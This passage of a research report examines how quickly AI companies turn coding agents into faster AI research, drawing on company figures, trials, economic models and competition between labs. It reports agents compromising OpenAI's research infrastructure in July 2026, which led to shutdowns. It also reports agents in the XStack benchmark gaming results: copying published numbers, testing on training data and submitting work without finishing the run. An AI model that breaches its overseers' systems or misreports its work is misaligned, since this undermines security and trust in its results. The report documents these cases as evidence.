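Sumner had also been working on Bun for five years, so he could recognise a bad translation. The port is strong evidence that agents can adapt to a large codebase when it has excellent tests and an expert in charge, but it doesn't show that a newcomer could have supervised the same job. Sumner works for Anthropic and used one of its models before release, so he isn't a neutral source. But outsiders can check part of his account. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust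 source files that appear to come from Bun.

Claude Code started using the Rust version of Bun on June 17, 34 days after Sumner merged it. About three quarters of the time between starting the port and first releasing it in Claude Code came after the merge. The new version of Bun itself was still in testing on July 8.

### Fewer questions for support teams

AI companies have published much less about how well agents work with the companies' research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel where those questions moved.

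Requests for help are better evidence of how much effort learning takes than the number of tokens researchers use, because a request is a fairly direct sign that somebody couldn't work something out alone. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, so a drop in experiments probably doesn't explain the fall in requests. But the infrastructure may also have become easier to use, or researchers may be messaging colleagues privately. OpenAI describes its evidence that agents are good at troubleshooting as anecdotal. People also intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so its agents haven't made colleagues unnecessary.

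### Experts in familiar code

An agent that saves people from looking things up should help less when they already know the code. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced open-source developers working in repositories they knew were 19% slower when they used AI. Other randomised trials listed by He and colleagues found that developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI.

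One plausible explanation is that these developers gained little from the agent's searching and reading, but still had to write instructions, wait for the output and check it. The trial alone can't show this, because its developers and tasks also differed from those in the other trials.

Coding agents have changed so much that the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. The company's older repositories also saw gains, but weak ones, which suggests that long-established code may still be harder for agents. A forecaster shouldn't assume that current agents slow experts down, or that experts gain as much as newcomers do.

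### A codebase built for agents

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI put a lot of effort into organising code for agents, which would be unnecessary if agents could adapt to any codebase. In late August 2025, the team started a new software product in an empty repository and banned its engineers from writing any code by hand. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

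Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed, and supplying them became the engineers' main job. They moved design decisions from chat threads into the repository, and they let Codex start its own copy of the app, look at the screen and read the logs. They also set strict rules about which parts of the code could depend on which others, and enforced them with automatic checks. The error messages from these checks included instructions for Codex on how to fix each problem.

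Even then, Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. It later wrote down its standards and had Codex regularly check the code for violations.

The team also had to learn how to write instructions for Codex. It first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents working in a repository. The file left less room in Codex's context for the task, made important rules hard to pick out from minor ones and quickly went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points Codex to more detailed documents.

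Google's teams also found that more guidance isn't always better. Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues credit the YouTube playbook with improving code quality, but they give the coding agent only the playbooks relevant to its current step. In the earlier migrations, pointing the model to too many places in a file sometimes worked less well than pointing to one. These are mostly lessons from practice, but they suggest that a company can't just give an agent all its documentation and expect it to adapt.

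Lopopolo's team started with an empty repository, so its experience doesn't show how long an old codebase would take to convert. He warns that others shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. Some companies may have made much of that investment already. Google's migrations relied on a searchable index, automatic tests and a review system that the company had built for people.

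Written rules also can't capture everything an experienced developer knows. A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, says that attempts to make this experience explicit "can only go so far". It argues that companies should direct human input to where it matters most, and shouldn't necessarily try to eliminate it.

### Is research code easier for agents?

Much of the code that AI researchers write is new, which should help agents. Much of it is also short-lived, so researchers may not care whether it will be easy to maintain. But research code often has poor documentation and few tests, which makes it harder for an agent to find its own mistakes. Bugs in a training program can also be harder to notice than bugs in a web page, because they may only make the model slightly worse. The researcher might then conclude that a good idea had failed.

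In *XStack*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 20 public research repositories. Each agent had to move a project from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, to JAX, and from graphics processors to Google's AI chips. It then had to reproduce a result without knowing the number the graders expected. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 15 of the 20 repositories, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 and each of the others on 8 or fewer. Opus 5 took an average of 8.7 hours per repository and cost an average of $92.

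The agents were much better at writing code than at checking it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the target number for 75% of the repositories, but only 45% also passed the checks on its method and on whether the trained model was a faithful copy. For Opus 5, the figures were 95% and 75%. One agent put the published result in its output alongside its own, and another tested a model on its training data. Cai and colleagues found that Opus 5, unlike the other agents, ran the original experiment to the end and compared the results before submitting its work. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol estimated that the full run would take a few hours and submitted its work without completing the run.

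Cai and colleagues considered more than 200 repositories and rejected most of them because of problems with their published numbers. In one they kept, the documentation gives an error score of about 1.92, but eight runs of the original code averaged 1.989. An agent that relied on the documentation could waste hours looking for a nonexistent bug.

Cai and colleagues didn't test product code, so their results can't show whether it is easier or harder for agents than the code they did test. The repositories they used are also public, and some may have been in the models' training data. An AI company's private code could be less familiar to an agent, unless the company trains a model on it.

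Agents may work very well on a research script written for one experiment. But the shared system that runs a company's largest training jobs is probably closer to old product code, because it lasts for years and many teams depend on it. Agents could therefore make small experiments much easier to set up but have less effect on changes to the main training system.

### Which causes of delay do agents remove?

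Agents' ability to adapt to a codebase is a relevant difference only if earlier tools lacked it, and they mostly did. FindBugs couldn't read a team's documentation, and Git couldn't rewrite itself to handle Windows. Google had programs that made changes across its codebase before it had language models, but they worked best when somebody could define the change exactly, whereas agents can handle much more variation.

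Whether this ability acts on a cause of delay depends on the cause:

| Cause of delay | What agents remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Much of the work of learning unfamiliar code and commands | Learning how to instruct and supervise agents |
| Integration | Much of the work of converting code and connecting systems | Missing tests, permissions and gradual release |
| Workflow | Some requests for technical help | Reorganising teams and review around a larger volume of code |
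| Trust | Errors that automatic tests can catch | Judging whether code is right when the tests can't show it |

The size of the effect varies greatly with the task. Google's engineers estimated that AI halved the time for migrating IDs. In the earlier example, integration accounts for one year of a four-year delay. Halving that year would save six months, and an eightfold speed-up would save ten and a half months. If learning accounts for another year and agents remove nearly all of that too, workflow and trust problems would still cause about two years of delay.

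Those two years could even grow if AI writes changes faster than people can review them.

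## Does the race to automate AI research speed absorption?

Clearing a review backlog or reorganising a team costs money and lowers output for weeks, so an ordinary company may put it off. An AI company may have more reason to do it anyway. If it automates research before its rivals do, the automated research could produce better models, which could then do more of the research, and the company's lead could grow. Critics of the argument from developer tools therefore expect AI companies to push through disruption that would have stalled an ordinary rollout.

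Suppose automation makes a company's research speed double smoothly every year, and one company starts automating three months before its rival. After a year it is ahead by about two and a half months of research at the original pace, and after two years by about eight. But the rival always reaches the same point within three months, so a growing lead is worth most to a company that can use it before then, for example to win customers or raise money for more computing power.

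### What the companies say they want

In a 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called AI that can conduct research to improve itself "the holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. By March 2026, OpenAI was calling a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026).

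In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern on time, and it kept March 2028 as the target date for an automated researcher. The intern does well-defined tasks under human direction, whereas, according to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher could set its own research questions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI. In one scenario, efficiency gains compound until a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In another, which Anthropic thinks is unlikely, progress stalls because judgement can't be scaled up or because chips and electricity run short.

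Statements like these take little effort to make, and they help companies attract investors and researchers. They also come with reservations. OpenAI, for example, says that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement.

Spending is better evidence of pressure. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. That is more than $12,600 over a month of 21 working days, about fifteen times the $856 per developer that the company with the doubling target spent on Claude Code each month. OpenAI's real cost is presumably well below the list price because it runs its own models. Still, few other companies would accept a bill near that size.

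### The cost of a disruption

*Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) studies technologies that force a company to cut output temporarily when it adopts them. A Minneapolis Fed account compares this disruption to changing mobile phone companies, but on the scale of a whole corporation.

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopoly is less willing to pay a fixed cost for a new technology, because it produces less than a competitive industry would. Holmes and his co-authors add that a monopoly also earns more on each unit, so it gives up more on every sale that it loses or delays during the switch. If it earns $50 a unit and a competitive company earns $5, the same interruption costs it ten times as much per unit. Competition therefore speeds up adoption by reducing what companies lose during the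 switch.

This reasoning doesn't fully apply to AI research. An AI company that disrupts its research mainly loses progress towards its next model, and that loss matters more when its rivals are close.

Consider a research team that reorganises around AI agents. It loses 20% of its output for two months and then produces 25% more than it used to. The loss adds up to 0.4 months of normal output. The team then gains 0.25 months of output every month, so it recovers the loss in $0.4/0.25 = 1.6$ months, or 3.6 months after it started. More generally, if a team loses a share $d$ of its output for $D$ months and then gains a share $g$, its net gain after $H$ months (for any $H$ longer than $D$) is

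$$N(H) = g(H - D) - dD,$$

measured in months of normal output.

Suppose a race makes each month of research worth three times as much to the company. The later gain and the lost weeks both triple in value, so the team still breaks even after 3.6 months. Higher stakes alone therefore don't make a company more willing to accept a temporary loss of research.

Whether reorganising now helps can depend heavily on the deadline, though. If the company expects a rival to release a new model in three months, a team that reorganises now will be 0.15 months of output behind on that date. If the company is aiming for an automated researcher in 18 months, the team will be 3.6 months of output ahead by then. AI companies face both kinds of deadline at once, so they can keep postponing a change that would help in the longer race because of the next release. The last Windows teams to move to Git delayed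 for a similar reason.

Higher stakes make a company more willing to spend money. The value of research may triple while the price of tokens or extra engineers stays the same, so a race should push companies towards changes that cost money rather than changes that take up researchers' time.

Coding agents may also cause little disruption at first. Developers at the company with the doubling target produced more from the month they started using AI. A willingness to accept losses would help more with deeper changes, such as reorganising teams or rebuilding the review process.

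### Competition in other industries

Iron ore mining is one of the best-documented cases of competition forcing companies to reorganise. James Schmitz, in *What Determines Productivity?* (2005), studied American and Canadian producers that had sold ore around the Great Lakes for nearly a century without foreign competition. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers began offering ore in Chicago at much lower prices. The local industry's labour productivity, which had changed little over the previous decade, doubled in a few years. Schmitz attributes most of the gains to changes in work practices.

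This supports the reply, because changing how people work is the part of absorption that should be slow if the argument from developer tools is right. But even an industry whose survival was at risk took years to change. The mines had also been sheltered from competition, so they probably had more waste to remove than an AI company that has always had strong rivals.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), found that patenting by British companies rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They explain that competition encourages companies that are level with their rivals to innovate but discourages those that have fallen behind. The leading AI companies are close enough to one another that competition probably encourages them more than it discourages them. But patents measure invention, so this is only indirect evidence about how fast a company absorbs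 a tool.

### Earlier tool users had rivals too

Google, Facebook and Microsoft faced fierce competition when they rolled out the tools described earlier, and their delays already reflect it. The race to automate AI research is therefore a reason to forecast faster absorption only to the extent that it is more intense than that earlier competition.

AI companies are probably pushing research assistants somewhat harder than companies pushed earlier developer tools. Static analysis helped Google avoid bugs, but nobody expected it to determine which company would lead the industry. An AI research assistant can help build its own successor, and OpenAI has made that a central goal. Leaders who see a tool this way are more likely to give it staff and computing time that would otherwise go to products.

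This pressure can reduce some causes of delay. Facebook released RacerD to its engineers ahead of schedule because of an urgent need. Pressure can also lead managers to require staff to use AI, as several companies have done, and lead companies to pay for tool builders like those who did most of the adapting at Google.

The race does less to build trust in AI-written code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now runs an automated Claude reviewer on proposed changes, and estimates that using it on every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. A company in a hurry can require less human review, which speeds up code changes without giving anyone more reason to trust them.

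The race's observed effect on absorption speed looks modest and uneven. OpenAI's engineers switched to Codex only somewhat faster than developers took up AI at the company with the doubling target, which isn't racing to automate AI research. Google is in the race and seems to have been several times slower than either company, though the measures differ.

The race also explains only part of OpenAI's speed, because the company has other advantages, such as free usage. A reasonable guess is that the race brought adoption forward by a few months. It may have sped up absorption more, since companies need a push to reorganise, but nobody has measured that.

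### When rivals control the tools

Competition also gives AI companies reasons to keep their tools from each other. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, an AI coding-tool company that OpenAI was interested in buying, less than five days' notice before cutting off its access to Claude. That summer Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's direct access to its models, according to The State of AI.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told his team to expect "a hit on productivity" but said the cutoff would push xAI to develop its own coding tools, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* (2026) reported that Wu believed Anthropic was applying a new policy to all its major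 competitors.

Building a replacement takes time, even for a company that trains its own models. Woo and Wayt report in *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding* that Musk described xAI as "currently behind on coding". Losing Claude can't be the only reason, since most of xAI's co-founders had also left.

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not give it any new ones before then. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. Musk had admitted in court that xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own.

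Losing OpenAI's models would have done Cursor little immediate damage. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI served 5% of Cursor's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Anthropic, which had shut out xAI's engineers seven months earlier, promised to keep increasing the computing power for Claude in Cursor.

OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. It extended access when the November deadline arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now also offers OpenAI's more capable Astra models. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections on how its models and their outputs are used. The companies did not disclose the financial terms (Reuters, *OpenAI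 reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

AI companies restrict their rivals in some cases and sell to them in others, depending on the money, the contract and how much they trust each other. These restrictions barely affect researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who can use their own companies' agents. But a company that is behind may depend on a rival's better agent, which the rival can withdraw within days. The race could therefore speed up absorption at the leading companies while slowing it at the others.

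### Pauses after safety incidents

The leading companies have also had to slow down because of their own agents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic paused or restricted some of its training after safety incidents the same year.

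Earlier developer tools didn't carry this risk. FindBugs, for example, could waste an engineer's time but couldn't attack the company's systems. This difference slows absorption, because a company has to limit what its agents can reach and researchers have to reorganise their work around those limits. OpenAI accepted such precautions in the middle of the race, even though competitive pressure could tempt a company to skip them.

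On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it imposed a second set of restrictions that required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the following week, according to OpenAI, the number of graphics processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

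The two percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. If Astra-class work started with 100 units, it lost about 59, and other work gained about 50. Since those 50 units were a 17.2% rise, other work must have started with about 293. Astra-class work therefore went from roughly a quarter of the total to a tenth, while the total fell by about 2%.

OpenAI's researchers evidently found other uses for the processors very quickly, as a company in a hurry would. But processors are so expensive that a company without rivals would also try to keep them busy, so the figures aren't strong evidence of competitive pressure. They also cover only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed and leave out the sharp fall in July.

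The figures measure where OpenAI used its processors, not what it learned, so they also don't show that research continued at nearly its old pace. An experiment on a weaker model may be a poor substitute for one on Astra, and if so, OpenAI lost much more than 2% of its progress that week.

How much output a team loses in a pause also depends on how well people can work without their agents. Suppose agents raise a team's output by 25%, and a pause takes up two weeks of a thirteen-week quarter. If the team returns to its old pace during the pause, its gain for the quarter falls to about 21%. If it can't work at all, the gain falls to about 6%. A company that has reorganised more thoroughly around its agents is probably closer to the 6% case.

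## Have AI companies turned heavy use into faster research?

A company loses little by pausing its agents unless they were speeding up its research. AI companies have published many figures on agents, but most measure agent use or code output. Toner and colleagues point out that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) distinguishes the acceleration of a model, a researcher, a company and the economy, and lists no public studies for the company as a whole. Some company-level figures have appeared since, but the evidence is weaker for those that more directly measure the pace of research.

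### How fast did AI take over the writing of code?

Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026, Anthropic put the share at over 80%. If the share started at 3%, the logistic measure applied earlier to older tools gives a 10–90% time of about 14 months. Starting points of 1% and 5% give 11 and 15 months. Google's 10–90% time, shown earlier, is about 36 months.

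Both companies report their own figures. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Google counts new code, and its series starts earlier. These differences in definition and starting date may explain some of the gap between 14 and 36 months.

Anthropic, which builds its own agent, seems to have handed over its coding about as quickly as an ordinary company with a generous budget. The company with the doubling target, which buys its agents, took at most ten months, measured by pull requests labelled as AI-written. That measure is probably easier to meet than Anthropic's, and the company started later, when agents were better.

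### More code, and how much more output?

Anthropic's engineers merged about the same number of lines of code per day from 2021 to 2024. The number began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024.

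Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and its own numbers are some evidence of this. If Claude wrote 80% of the lines, the other 20% is still about 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024, even though engineers presumably type much less now. Some of that 20% is probably Claude's work that Anthropic failed to trace, and some is in files that other programs generated.

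Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic benefited, but it didn't save four years of work, because it would never have had someone spend that long on the job.

Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

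### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median reported speedup was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on new tasks when those tasks take less time. Suppose a researcher uses AI to do in one week what would once have taken three. One week's worth of that work is her usual research. The other two weeks' worth is dashboards and side analyses that she would not have built by hand, and that are worth half as much per week of work. She is working three times as fast, but her output is worth only $1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2$ times as much. Value is the better measure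 for forecasting research progress.

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the 2026 survey. They may be better calibrated or may be overcorrecting. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

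The survey is weak evidence about AI companies in particular, because academics and PhD students made up 37% of the sample and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. It is useful here mainly for showing how much a question's wording can change the answers. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's polls count tasks they took on only because they had AI, even though the question was meant to exclude such tasks. That would inflate the fourfold estimate.

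Anthropic has used even smaller polls to support important judgements. Its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which describe each model's abilities and risks, reported surveys of fewer than 20 people. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR doubts that such surveys give calibrated answers. It also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. So METR thinks staff probably overstate their gains, but it doesn't conclude that the gains are too small to matter.

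### What does it mean for Claude to lead 26% of the work?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, running from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI alone). At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude "leads" at AL4, which means it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March.

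Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The ratings could be too high if Claude overstates its own contribution or relies on records in which staff exaggerate it.

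In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A task that mostly consists of waiting for a training run can move from AL3 to AL4 and take just as long. The researcher then has more time for other work, which speeds up research only if that work was holding it up.

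Claude's share rose steeply. If it went from 1% to 26% in six months and is heading for 100%, it would reach 50% around October 2026 and 90% by early 2027 on the logistic curve. But the early part of a curve looks much the same whether its ceiling is 100% or 40%. Anthropic plans to update its measures regularly, so outsiders should soon see whether the share starts to level off.

By OpenAI's measure, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. Runtime is a weak measure of useful work, for the same reason that token counts are. A few people also account for much of the use. A researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 of AI a day at customer prices, more than ten times the median.

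OpenAI also sorted its researchers' use of agents into the six phases of research described in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August, agents were doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. Planning takes few words, so this measure may understate how much agents influence it.

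OpenAI's number of experiments per researcher, which reached a record in August, comes closest to measuring research itself. But OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, which would let researchers run more experiments even without agents. The extra experiments may also be smaller or less informative. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these figures do, though it says many of its staff believe agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

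### Why faster coding gives a smaller gain in research

An Anthropic employee describes the current division of work as one in which people have the ideas, and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times as fast as before. The effect on the whole job follows from the same arithmetic as Narayanan's estimate for software work. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

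$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast. If 60% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the result is $1/(0.4 + 0.06) \approx 2.2$. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

After that change, the part that AI didn't speed up takes 87% of the remaining time. Making the fast part 20 times faster instead of 10 raises the overall speedup only from 2.2 to 2.3 times, while cutting the slow part by a quarter instead raises it to 2.8. Tasks that AI makes ten times faster would have to make up 83% of the original work to produce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported.

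As with Narayanan's estimate, the gain could be larger if people change how they work. For example, when experiments take little effort, a researcher can try ten ideas instead of arguing about which is best. Review, computing power and research judgement probably account for most of what remains slow.

Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck as the company produces more code. Staff working with Claude also now come up with far more ideas and projects than Anthropic can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. Anthropic thinks companies may get better at finding and fixing such bottlenecks with practice, which is close to what this report calls absorption.

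An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them, however quickly an agent wrote the code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

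We can use the salary figure to estimate roughly how much research effort rises when researchers become more productive. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending determines how much output rises when that input grows. With a labour share of one third, a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by a third of a percent. If that share stays the same, doubling every researcher's productivity multiplies research effort by about 1.3, and quadrupling it multiplies research effort by $4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$.

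These results could be too high if researchers can do little with their extra time without more chips, or too low if they use that time to design experiments that need less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

### Can agents do the research itself?

Research judgement is the hardest part of the remainder to measure. One approach is to give an agent a real research question and ask an expert to grade the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, did this with the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each question.

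The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. The contrast is striking even though two papers are a very small sample and the graders might have been less open to a different approach, having already answered the questions in their own way.

Anthropic reports a much better result in AI safety. Its Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak model does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. However, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic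 sells.

The two results are compatible if agents do well mainly when they can check their own progress. Anthropic's researchers had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so an agent could try an idea and see at once whether the score went up. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents open-ended questions, so the agents also had to work out what would count as a good answer.

Anthropic also ran a smaller test of judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In 127 other moments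 where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results show that models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than a researcher's.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D* argues that an AI system's failure to do research alone is not evidence about how much it can accelerate research, because a company can speed up its researchers with agents that write code, run experiments and spot anomalies. That seems right for moderate speed-ups. An agent that does all the engineering can help a great deal even if it has no research judgement, but the remaining work limits the speed-up.

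Anthropic thinks this limit is high. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, choosing research directions may be only a small part of the work. But people still have to decide which results to trust, even for routine fixes, and a company that trusts the wrong ones can quickly waste a lot of computing power.

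### Are the gains feeding on themselves?

Research could also speed up because better models help produce the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Agents could make a company's research 50% faster and still fall well short of it.

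Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research effort} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1.$$

The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a company needs to reach a given capability, with growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this term at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the third term at about 6.5. The loop is therefore strong enough if one extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about $1/6.5$, or 15%.

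To see whether the loop had reached that level, they took the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll at face value and assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model of that month. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to a factor of $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$ per point, or 9%. Meeting the condition throughout would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

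The 9% is probably too high as an average, because it treats individual output as if it were research effort. Applying the labour share of one third used above reduces the fourfold gain to 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. The estimate also combines a poll about Mythos Preview with an index score for Opus 4.8.

But an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points raised researchers' output to only 1.3 times its old level, which is METR's median estimate for the value of AI in March 2025, and the next eight raised it to four times. The later points would be worth 15% each, right at the threshold. This example again takes the fourfold figure at face value, so it isn't a good estimate of where Anthropic is now. But it shows why Cunningham and colleagues can find the loop too weak so far without ruling out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

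Going by their numbers, a real gain might also be hard to notice. If research effort has had to triple each year to keep efficiency tripling, a one-time 1.6-fold rise in effort speeds up progress only for a while. Progress eventually returns to its old rate, leaving the company about five months ahead of where it would have been. To stay faster, the company needs the gains from AI to keep growing.

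AI may also speed up only one part of model training. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that process can never raise the overall gain above 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which fade once the easy improvements have been made.

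Anthropic's standard speed test may be an example. Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures don't measure real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have presumably already tuned the code for Anthropic's largest training runs.

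If AI research sped up a lot, models should eventually improve faster. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can complete has been doubling about every four months, rather than every seven months as before. But agents aren't necessarily the cause. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the faster trend in its index to early 2024, about a year before Claude Code. Coding agents can't have started that trend, though they may be helping to sustain it.

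Individual models are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos Preview's jump in capability may reflect a larger model and more computing power. If so, progress could slow again with later models. Todd concludes that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

### Slow absorption or a limit of capability?

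Research seems to have sped up much less than coding. One possible explanation, based on past developer tools, is that AI companies haven't finished reorganising. It's also possible that the agents can't do the rest of the work yet, or that the companies are waiting for chips. The table shows how these explanations fit each part of research that is still slow.

| What holds up research | Likely explanation | What would shorten the delay |
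|---|---|---|
| Changes waiting for a reviewer | Mostly absorption | New review rules, better tests, more reviewers |
| Choosing among too many ideas | Absorption and capability | Clearer priorities, or models with better judgement |
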